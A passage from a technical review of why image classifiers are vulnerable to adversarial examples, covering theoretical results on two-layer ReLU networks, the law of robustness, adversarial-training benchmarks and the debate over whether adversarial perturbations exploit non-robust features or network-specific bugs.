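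A second network halves the weights and drops the constant terms. It gives the same outputs on the training inputs with smaller parameters, so it is closer to the kind of network training tends to produce. However, all the other units are now exactly at the point of switching on. If an attacker raises each of the n/2 coordinates belonging to the opposite class by 4/√n, each of the opposing units outputs 4/n. Together they reduce the network's output from 1 to −1, which changes its answer. The length of this perturbation is 2√2, or about 2.8, however large n is.

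Vardi and colleagues proved that if the training inputs have length √n and are nearly perpendicular, every two-layer ReLU network to which this kind of training can converge has a similar weakness, whatever its width. Adding or subtracting the same vector changes the network's answer for every training input. For N inputs split fairly evenly between the classes, the vector's length is of order √(n/N), and N can be proportional to n if the inputs are close enough to perpendicular. A robust network exists for the same data, and the distance from the inputs to its boundary grows as √n.

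The theorem covers only small datasets of very dissimilar inputs. CIFAR-10 meets neither condition. It has 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions, and its images are far from perpendicular to one another because pixel values are never negative. In experiments with random inputs, however, the same perturbation still worked when the inputs greatly outnumbered the dimensions, and varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

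In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) removed the limit on the number of training inputs and proved a result about new inputs. Their data form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres of length √n, and all the inputs in a cluster have the same label. Once the training set contains at least k(ln n)² examples, or about 64 per cluster for n = 3,072, training finds a network that classifies almost all new inputs correctly, even if the network has far more parameters than there are training examples. However, a perturbation of order √(n/k) fools it on almost all new inputs.

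Two classifiers for 300 tight clusters in 3,072 dimensions, with exactly perpendicular centres, show why. A robust network can give each cluster its own unit, so that near any input the output depends only on the direction of that input's cluster. The boundary is then about 28 away from the input. A linear classifier can add up all the centres, each multiplied by its label. It also classifies the clusters correctly, but its output changes with movement towards any of the 300 centres, so the boundary is only √(3,072/300), or 3.2, away. A nearest-neighbour classifier would be robust on these data, but trained networks are fragile in much the same way as the linear classifier.

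These theorems may also explain transfer. The harmful direction is the sum of the training inputs or cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. It depends on the data, not the starting weights, so networks trained separately on similar data share it. This is close to the 2014 proposal that trained networks all resemble the same linear classifier, but this result is proved, for two-layer networks on artificial data.

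### Weights that training never changes

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found a simpler cause of fragility when the data lie exactly on a flat subspace. Gradient descent updates a first-layer hidden unit's weights by adding or subtracting multiples of the training inputs. Every update therefore lies in the subspace, and the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value.

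This leftover part doesn't affect the network's outputs on the training data, but an attacker can use it. If ℓ of the n dimensions are perpendicular to the data and a share s of the hidden units is active at an input, the part of the gradient perpendicular to the data has length at least √(sℓ/2n) with high probability. This bound is about 0.5 when half the units are active and nearly all dimensions are perpendicular to the data. If the gradient stayed the same, an output of 1 would fall to zero within a distance of about 2. For comparison, a typical input in 3,072 dimensions has length 55.

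A large gradient doesn't guarantee a nearby boundary, so Melamed and colleagues also proved that moving any input on the subspace in one particular direction off it changes the network's answer. This proof requires many more perpendicular dimensions than hidden units, so for images the size of CIFAR-10's it covers only networks with a handful of hidden units.

Unlike in boundary tilting, the network here becomes fragile without overfitting. The theory suggests two remedies, starting with smaller weights or adding a penalty on large weights. The penalty shrinks the leftover part a little at every step. To test the first remedy, the team reduced MNIST digits to their 32 main directions of variation and trained a three-layer network on them. Smaller starting weights increased the boundary's distance from the digits in directions off the subspace and hardly changed it in directions along the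 subspace.

Leftover weights probably explain only part of the vulnerability of image networks. The 216 main directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, but the images still vary slightly in the other directions, so training does affect the weights along them. Engineers also routinely train image networks with a penalty on large weights, yet the networks remain easy to fool.

### When training does reach a robust solution

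Whether training produces a robust network depends on the type of hidden unit. Min and Vidal proved in 2025 that a shallow network trained on clustered data becomes robust if its units raise the ReLU's output to a power. The example with one non-zero coordinate per input suggests why this helps. The attack there relies on 1,536 opposing units that each output 4/3,072. Squaring these outputs would reduce their total from 2 to about 0.003.

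Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) point out in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* that Min and Vidal's result assumes infinitely small steps and doesn't establish how long training takes. They studied ordinary gradient descent on a ReLU network with two hidden units and two training points, at −1 and 1. Training converges to the best boundary, which is at 0, but for almost all starting weights the remaining distance shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps.

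The boundary's position is a fraction, with a numerator that depends on the two units' constants and a denominator that depends on their weights. The numerator settles at a value fixed by the starting weights, while the denominator grows only as ln t, where t is the number of training steps. In about 10% of successful runs from standard starting weights, the numerator is at least 1. Getting within 0.01 of the best boundary in those runs requires a denominator of at least 100, which takes roughly e^100, or 10^43, steps to reach.

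Smorodinsky and colleagues expect larger networks to converge at least as slowly. But once the denominator reaches 10 in such a run, the boundary is within 0.1 of the best position, so the training points keep 90% of their maximum possible distance from it. Slow convergence therefore reduces robustness slightly in this example, whereas the boundary in the fragile networks of Frei and colleagues is many times closer to the training points than it needs to be.

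### The law of robustness

Even a perfect training method might fail if the network is too small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered a network with p parameters that fits N noisy training examples in n dimensions more closely than the noise would allow a correct model to fit them. They proved that its Lipschitz constant, the most it can amplify a small change in its input, is at least of order

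√(Nn/p).

Fitting N examples usually takes about N parameters, and the bound is then √n. To keep the Lipschitz constant fixed as n grows, the network needs about Nn parameters, n times as many as fitting alone requires.

The proof is easiest to follow with random labels of +1 and −1. By concentration of measure, a function with Lipschitz constant L chosen before seeing the data stays close to its average on almost all inputs, so it can't often be near +1 and also often near −1. The probability that it fits all N labels is at most about exp(−Nn/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about Nn/L², which rearranges to the bound above.

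The law rests on three assumptions:

- The parameters are not astronomically large, and the network's output changes smoothly with them.
- The inputs come from a distribution with concentration of measure, or from a mixture of such distributions.
- The labels are noisy, and the network fits part of the noise.

Without noise, a small smooth network might fit the data perfectly. Fitting noise makes networks fragile in some constructed cases, such as Nakkiran's black-and-white images, but most benchmark labels are correct. The second assumption also matters, because *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a weaker bound of √(N/p) for any distribution, under which a number of parameters proportional to N may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that later work extended the law from squared error to common classification losses.

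In a discussion they call highly speculative, Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues. Because digits vary in far fewer than 784 ways, Bubeck and Sellke used an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which puts the required number of parameters at 1 to 10 million. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. For ImageNet, they estimated that 10 to 100 billion parameters would be needed, while the robust networks of the time had at most a billion.

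Size may be necessary for robustness but is not enough, since the networks in the theorems of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues are fragile at any width. The Lipschitz constant also measures the network's slope at its steepest point anywhere in the input space, which may be far from any image.

### How far adversarial training has got

The best confirmed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is 73.71%, up from 44% for the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues under the same attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) with a network that also classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. They trained it mostly on synthetic images, 300 million of them distinct, which fits the finding that robustness needs more data.

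To find out how much further scale could go, they trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted the loss under attack with a formula that, for perfect synthetic images, reduces to

loss = A/P^α + B/D^β + E,

where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, α and β are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. It corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%, even with unlimited computing power.

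The formula helped the team train more efficiently. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59%, beating an earlier record-holder that had 267 million parameters and used the same amount of computation. But getting close to the limit would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the time. The record network used a little over 10^21, so this estimate extrapolates a fitted curve across nine orders of magnitude, which is risky. The formula also assumes the same kind of network and training method.

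Three members of the team then classified the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. They averaged about 64% correct, and did about 25 percentage points better on the unaltered versions. If people got all the other images right, human accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, about 17 points above the network's. This estimate is generous and based on only three people, and the attack was designed to fool the network, not people.

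The team judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer showed anything clear or seemed to show something else. For 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, so the gap is still 17 points. Earlier work that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones, so the human score may fall as networks improve.

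Nobody has clearly beaten the record since 2024. *MeanSparse* (2024) modifies the record-holding network after training, which raised its accuracy under 50-step PGD from 76.36% to 78.21% and barely changed its accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel's July 2026 comparison ranks the modified network first, although it scores just below the original under an attack adapted to the modification. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the original network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, first. The lack of progress is consistent with their forecast of slow gains, but fewer people may also be competing, since Bunzel's list for this budget contains no network published after 2024.

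## From 2019: predictive features that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that adversarial perturbations often contain real evidence about the wrong class. On this account, photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label even on new images, and training only for accuracy does not discourage a network from using them. People can't see the patterns, so an attacker can change them without making the picture look different. Many of the earlier explanations treat a perturbation as largely unrelated to the task. It might exploit a direction in which images hardly vary, or weights that training never changed.

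### Useful and robust features

For two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is useful if

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over images and their labels. In other words, f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label on average after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation for every image:

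E[min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second test even when γ = 0, which means an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

Goh (2019) showed in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that the attack subtracts a fixed amount from the usefulness of a linear feature. If f(x) = a·x/s, where s is the scaling factor, an ℓ∞ budget of ε lowers usefulness by ε‖a‖₁/s. The earlier example had 100 strong pixel values (class averages of ±1), 2,972 weak ones (±0.2) and noise with a standard deviation of 5. Adding up the strong values, each multiplied by the sign of its class average, gives a feature with a usefulness of 0.89. Doing the same with the weak values gives 0.91. A budget of 0.5 lowers the first to 0.45 and the second to −1.36. Ordinary training still slightly favors the fragile feature over the robust one,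 because the fragile feature is slightly more useful when there is no attack.

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves a similar result for a two-layer convolutional network on artificial data with both kinds of feature. The network mainly learns the non-robust feature under ordinary training, while adversarial training suppresses that feature and strengthens the robust one.

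### Removing fragile features from the training images

If fragile features in the data cause the vulnerability, then ordinary training on images without them should produce a robust network. Nobody can list all the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter them. This network's last layer before the class scores represents an image x as a list of numbers, g(x). For each CIFAR-10 training image x, they took a different training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until its list was close to g(x). They gave the adjusted image the label of x. The features that the robust network uses then match the label, and anything left of the starting image is unrelated to the label because that image was chosen at random.

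As a control, they rebuilt the images the same way with an ordinary network. The table shows the accuracy of networks trained on each set and tested on the original test images.

| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ2 budget 0.25 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
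| Ordinary, on images rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training produced a partly robust network when only the training images were changed, so the vulnerability depends at least partly on the data. However, the network was much less robust than the one used to rebuild the images. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and attacked the network with a larger perturbation budget (ℓ∞, 8/255). Its accuracy fell to 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

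Crawford and colleagues then used the network trained on rebuilt images to rebuild the images again. The results looked like their starting images, as they do when an ordinary network does the rebuilding, so the new network apparently used fragile features too. This may be because a network can compute a robust feature by combining many fragile ones, in which case no training set can contain only robust features.

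### Training on wrong labels

The best-known experiment tests whether fragile features are enough to classify images. It has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class and run PGD until the network gives that answer. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, or about 2 brightness steps per pixel value.
3. Label the perturbed image with the target class. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.
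4. Train a new network on this set and test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

In one version, the target is a random class. In the other, it is always the next class on the list, so the target is "cat" for birds, "deer" for cats and "frog" for dogs. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images for CIFAR-10 and for nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, such as dogs, birds and fish.

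| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, labels shifted by one class | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Guessing | 10% | 11% |

The result for shifted labels is more surprising. In the training set, every bird is labelled "cat" and every cat is labelled "deer". A network that learned from the visible content would call an ordinary cat a deer. But the new network gave the true class for 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images and the shifted class for only 16.2%. It must have learned the true classes from the perturbations, because everything else in the training images supported the shifted ones.

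When the team made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, the result reversed. The new network gave the true class 5.8% of the time and the shifted class 65.5% of the time. Perturbations of this size made with a robust network apparently contain too little evidence to outweigh the visible content.

The effect has held up in replications, but its size varies. Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, obtained 46.8% with random labels and 21.9% with a fixed reassignment of the classes, which is still about twice the accuracy of guessing.

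### An explanation of transfer

Non-robust features would explain why networks trained on different halves of MNIST share some weak directions. If a faint pattern distinguishes cats from dogs throughout a dataset, both halves contain it, and both networks are likely to learn it. A perturbation that reverses the pattern then fools both.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the shifted-label images they had made with a ResNet-50. The better a design learned from these images, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinarily trained network of that design. The explanation predicts this result, but five designs are a small sample, and designs that resemble a ResNet-50 might score high on both measures for some other reason.

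### A mismatch between the data and the norm

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a case that they could solve exactly. Two classes follow bell-curve distributions with averages μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ, a matrix that describes how much the data vary in each direction. The most accurate classifier uses the sign of

x·Σ⁻¹μ,

which divides each direction's evidence by its variance. A small change therefore counts for a lot in a direction where the data hardly vary. The classifier in effect measures distances relative to the spread of the data, whereas the attacker's ℓ2 budget treats all directions alike.

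Suppose the class averages are (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and the standard deviation is 1 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second. Each coordinate separates the classes equally well. The best weights are 1 and 10, which give 92% accuracy. The resulting boundary is only 0.2 from each class average, although the averages are 2 apart. The second coordinate is a non-robust feature for any attacker whose budget is well above 0.1.

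They proved that, for a fixed total variance, an attacker does the least damage when the data vary equally in all directions. (In this theorem the attacker pays a penalty for longer perturbations instead of having a strict budget.) They also proved that adversarial training learns the correct averages but replaces Σ with

½Σ + (1/λ)I + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²),

where I is the identity matrix and λ gets smaller as the budget grows. This acts as if the data varied more than they do, which matters most where the true variance is small. With λ = 10, the weights in the example become 0.84 and 0.73. The boundary moves out to 0.82 from the class averages, and accuracy falls to 86%.

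The second coordinate resembles the low-variance direction in Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting, but here it helps predict the class. A penalty that stops overfitting would remove a useless tilt but not this one, because this one also improves accuracy on new data.

### Leakage of robust cues

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published a set of comments on the paper, with replies. One concern was that the perturbations might contain faint versions of robust features. Suppose a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If the new labels are random, the feature is initially unrelated to them. But PGD slightly raises it in images with the target "cat" and lowers it in images with the target "dog". The feature then agrees weakly with the new labels, and a network could learn to classify ordinary cats and dogs from it.

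Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much accuracy this could explain. He trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and used its ten scores, which are provably robust features, as the only inputs to a second linear classifier trained on the relabelled images. The second classifier got 23.5% of unaltered test images right when the training labels were random and 6.81% when they were shifted. With random labels, the full network got 63.3% right, and guessing would get 10%. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which matches the figure for the ImageNet groups.) The 23.5% is a lower bound, because a deep network could pick up robust cues that a linear classifier misses.

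Leakage can't explain the result for shifted labels, so the 43.7% is better evidence than the 63.3%. With shifted labels, the robust features agree strongly with the wrong class, and the perturbations are too small to reverse them, so these features lower the accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) say in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they designed the shifted version partly for this reason.

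The same caution applies to medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five datasets. On images of tissue samples, the new network reached 59.24% accuracy, averaged over the classes, compared with 11% for guessing, though some of that accuracy may come from leakage.

Mouton and colleagues also compared ordinary and adversarial training on the same tissue images. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.55% to 76.08%, but raised it from 24.89% to 45.78% on images degraded by blur, noise and similar changes. If adversarial training works by discouraging non-robust features, those features are useful on familiar images and unreliable when conditions change. Training on degraded images might have narrowed the gap, but the team didn't try it.

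### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also make adversarial examples that don't depend on shared features. He trained ten extra networks of the same design as the target network f, and chose the perturbation to minimise

L(f, x + δ, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x + δ, y),

where t is the wrong class, y is the true one and f₁ to f₁₀ are the extra networks. Each step pushes the target network towards the wrong answer and the other ten towards the right one. Nakkiran then tested whether the examples fooled a freshly trained network, and repeated the experiment with shifted labels.

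| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools the target network | Fools a fresh network | Trained on shifted labels: gives the true class | Trained on shifted labels: gives the shifted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His examples fooled the target network almost every time but rarely fooled a newly trained one. A network trained on these examples learned their visible content but nothing about the true classes. Many images therefore have nearby errors that are specific to one network, as well as errors that networks share.

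The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the second term of the loss rewards perturbations that make the other networks more likely to assign the image to its true class. In the shifted-label training set, this strengthens the evidence for the shifted class. The perturbations may therefore contain misleading features, which would also lower accuracy on the true classes.

The table also qualifies the 2019 result. With ordinary PGD and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the new network predicted the shifted class more often than the true one. It still learned something from non-robust features, since its 23.7% accuracy is well above chance, but they affected its predictions less than the visible content did, unlike in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues.

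The data in Nakkiran's second construction has no fragile features. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is either all black or all white, with pixel values of −1 or 1 plus random noise of up to 0.1. 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can tell black from white even if an attacker changes every pixel by almost 0.9. But after a ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image.

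The network became fragile during training and was still robust after one pass through the data. Later it had to fit the wrong labels, which meant giving opposite answers to nearly identical pictures, and its output became very steep. Both the pixel noise and the wrong labels are necessary for this fragility. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier became fragile in much the same way when they replaced some of its training pictures with noise.

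### The original authors' answer

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had not meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that they result purely from the dataset. They argued that fixing a network's bugs, for instance by reducing overfitting, will not remove the vulnerability as long as useful non-robust features remain. Nakkiran's results don't contradict this narrower claim. Engstrom and colleagues thought his examples supported the link between features and transfer, because the perturbations that a new network could not learn from also failed to fool one.

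They also answered a comment by Eric Wallace, who suggested that the relabelled images merely copy the first network's behaviour into the second. Each training label is the first network's answer to the perturbed image, but the same is true of nearly all of Nakkiran's images, and networks trained on those didn't learn to classify normal photographs. So copying the first network's answers is not enough, and the perturbations must also contain something that occurs in ordinary images of the class.

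### Other ways of learning

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) objected that Ilyas and colleagues had tested usefulness only on networks trained with labels, and argued that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways. They tried three methods that need no labels: contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of the same image; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion, which removes noise.

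For each of four training methods, one of which used labels, they trained a network on images rebuilt with a robust or an ordinary network, then trained a linear classifier on the new network's internal representation. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy obtained with natural images, and took the lowest ratio across the four methods as the score. On CIFAR-10, the robust features scored 0.791 and the non-robust ones 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134. The non-robust features on Tiny-ImageNet scored 0.645 when only the method that used labels was counted. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods.

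Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit a particular way of learning. The results show that these features are less general than robust ones, but not that they fail to predict the label. Images rebuilt with an ordinary network mostly look like the random image the rebuilding started from. A method that fills in missing patches has to represent that visible content, which is unrelated to the label, and representing a faint pattern on top of it helps little with the task. The faint pattern is useful to a network trained with labels because it predicts them.

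The experiments on transfer are harder to answer. If every network could find the same fragile patterns in natural images, attacks should also transfer between networks trained by different methods. They mostly don't, which suggests that the way a network learns largely determines which patterns it uses.

### Separating features from bugs

Crawford and colleagues set out to measure how many adversarial examples are of each kind. They call an example a bug if it doesn't add or remove predictive features of the data. Their test is whether other networks notice the change. For each attacked network, they trained four more with the same design and method but different random starting weights, and averaged their outputs into one set of class probabilities. The measure is

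JS(original, perturbed) / typical JS between clean images of the two classes,

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A value near 1 means that the four networks' answer changed about as much as it would between real images of the two classes. A value near 0 means that it hardly changed, so the weakness is peculiar to the attacked network.

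The table shows the share of successful CIFAR-10 adversarial examples with a value below 0.1. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that searches for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware minimisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not given |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not given |
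| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not given | not given | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not given | not given | 3.5% |

Bugs are common at small perturbation budgets but nearly vanish at large ones. Sharpness-aware minimisation reduced the share of bugs but didn't make the features more robust. The average ℓ2 perturbation needed to change the features was 0.38 with or without it, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

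Random changes to the images also separated the two kinds of example. The team made adversarial examples with ordinary PGD and with Nakkiran's method, both with a budget of 16/255, then flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured them slightly. The network still gave the attacker's chosen class for 95.1% of the PGD examples but only 3.9% of those made with Nakkiran's method. It returned to the original class for 85.7% of the Nakkiran examples.

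The shares in the table may exaggerate how different the two kinds are. PGD keeps increasing the network's confidence after the answer has changed, so it goes far beyond the boundary with a large budget but may only just cross it with a budget of 1/255. Tramèr and colleagues found that a second network's boundary is often slightly further out in the same direction. A perturbation that stops between the two boundaries would count as a bug, but a longer one in the same direction would count as a feature. Crawford and colleagues accept that the two kinds probably lie on a spectrum.

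Another difficulty with using agreement between networks to identify features of the data is that the four extra networks have the same design, training data and training method as the attacked one. If that method gave all five the same unnecessary weakness, the measure would classify the weakness as a feature.

### What "feature" has to mean

Nakkiran called the 2019 definition vacuous. Because a feature can be any function, one can take a robust feature, keep its values on natural images and reverse them everywhere else. The result is just as useful on the data, but tiny perturbations can reverse it. Every dataset that has a robust feature therefore has a non-robust one too, including the black and white squares. The definition is informative only if it restricts which functions count as features, for example to those that a particular kind of network tends to learn.

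Goh found a similar problem among simple linear features. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that is useful and non-robust by the definition, even though the fragile part predicts nothing. A better example of a useful, non-robust feature is the sum of many features that are each fragile and nearly useless alone, such as weak pixel values. Goh considered it an open problem to find a short definition that separates these two cases.

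The shifted-label experiment does separate them. In a mixture, the attack would reverse only the useless part. The robust part would still agree with the visible class, so the new network would learn to match visible classes with the wrong labels and fail on ordinary images. This suggests a test for whether a perturbation contains a feature of the data. It does if a new network can learn from images with such perturbations, even though their visible content points to other classes, and then classify unaltered images better than chance. Ordinary PGD perturbations pass this test, but Nakkiran's do not. The result depends on the kind of network and how it learns, so it doesn't establish that every learner could use the pattern.

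Passing the test also doesn't show what the pattern is. Springer and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are separate artefacts of the dataset or small parts of visible things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They trained networks on relabelled images and tested them on images rebuilt with robust networks, in which only robust features should predict the class. If non-robust features were separate artefacts, the networks should do no better than guessing. With fixed wrong labels, which rule out leakage, accuracy was 22% to 24% on the ImageNet groups, about twice the rate of guessing, but only 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10. At least some non-robust features seem tied to visible ones, though the evidence from CIFAR-10 is weak.

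A pattern that predicts the label on average should also mislead on some natural images. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for such cases among the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 was right and an ordinary one wrong on 4.28% of them, and only the ordinary one was right on 10.00%. Removing fine detail from the first group raised the ordinary network's accuracy from zero to 31.8%, and they take this as evidence that fine detail had misled it. But they had chosen these images because the network got them wrong, so any change could only raise its accuracy. Trimming 2% from the images' edges removed about a third of the group, and other images replaced them. This turnover would also happen if many images lay close to a decision boundary.

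### Features and the shape of the boundary

Shamir and colleagues explain the relabelling result without appealing to features. In their dimpled manifold model, the first network's boundary runs just below the cat images and just above the guacamole images. An attack moves each cat image down through the boundary and each guacamole image up through it. The second network trains on these displaced images with the attack's labels, so its boundary first settles near them and then bends back around them. The boundary ends up almost where the first network's was, so the second network classifies ordinary cat images correctly. Shamir and colleagues note that their explanation need not contradict the one based on features.

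Nakkiran's examples are hard to explain with this model. They also cross the first network's boundary and have the attack's labels, yet the second network learns nothing about the true classes from them. Defenders of the model would have to explain why examples that cross the boundary in some directions off the manifold teach a new network about the true classes, while examples that cross it in other directions do not.

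The relabelling result implies that the perturbations that teach a new network must involve directions in which natural images of different classes differ, if only slightly. If every natural image had the same value in some direction, a network could learn to rely on that direction from perturbed images, but this would not help it classify unaltered ones. This result is compatible with boundaries tilted along low-variance directions, and with the weak but numerous pixel values in the linear explanation. It is harder to reconcile with the view that all adversarial perturbations point straight off the manifold.

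Nakkiran's examples may correspond to the random starting weights that training leaves unchanged in Melamed and colleagues' theorem. These weights differ between networks, so perturbations that exploit them shouldn't transfer to other networks or help train a new one. By contrast, the shared harmful direction in Frei and colleagues' theorems could look like a feature, even though a robust network for the same data doesn't need it.

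That possibility makes it hard to tell from relabelling alone whether the vulnerability comes from the images or from how networks represent them. Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, could also explain the same result. The feature-based account explains why ordinary attacks transfer between networks and why a new network can learn from their perturbations, but not how close the boundary must be to the images. A robust network for the same images could use the same evidence differently.

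## From 2022: more features than dimensions

The relabelling experiments show that networks rely on faint predictive patterns, but not how networks store them. Since 2022, several researchers have argued that the way networks store features can itself create adversarial examples. If a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, the features overlap, so changing one also changes the readings of others.

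"Feature" has a narrower meaning here than in the 2019 definition, which could include any function of the image. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use it to mean roughly a property of the input, such as a curve or a dog's snout, that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron.

### Features as directions

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of m numbers, or a point in m-dimensional space. Suppose each feature i has its own direction vᵢ, of length 1, in that space. The layer's output is then

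h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ,

where aᵢ is how strongly feature i is present and k is the number of features. A later layer can read feature j by taking the inner product of vⱼ and h. If all the directions are perpendicular, the reading is exactly aⱼ. But only m directions can be mutually perpendicular, so with more features than dimensions the reading becomes

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ).

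The extra sum is called interference, and storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

Networks can store more features than they have dimensions with few errors because most features are absent from most images. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features, a and b, that are each either 0 or 1 and share a single dimension, h = a − b. A ReLU applied to h recovers a, and a ReLU applied to −h recovers b. Both outputs are correct unless both features are present, in which case h = 0 and both ReLUs output 0. If each feature independently occurs in 1% of inputs, this happens in 1 of every 10,000 inputs, while a network that stored only a would miss b in 1 of every 100.

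With more features, some overlaps are usually positive, and a ReLU alone can't remove them. If a layer stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by 0.20 or more. The network can subtract a small constant from each reading, which removes weak interference but slightly lowers the correct readings.

### How small changes add up

If an attacker changes each feature i by a small amount δᵢ, the reading of a target feature t changes by the sum of δᵢ(vᵢ·vₜ). If 80 features each overlap with the target by 0.2 and the attacker raises each by 0.1, the target's reading rises by 80 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.6. The target would then register as strongly present even though it isn't in the image. Ordinary interference is much weaker. If five of those features are present at a strength of 0.5, and their overlaps with the target have random signs, together they typically change its reading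 by only about 0.22.

This is the same dot product as in the 2014 linear explanation, but inside the network and with overlaps between features in place of weights. It also suggests an answer to Tanay and Griffin, who objected that an ordinary image's score can grow as fast as the change an attack makes to it. An ordinary image contains few of the features, so few of the overlaps affect its score, but an attacker can exploit all of them.

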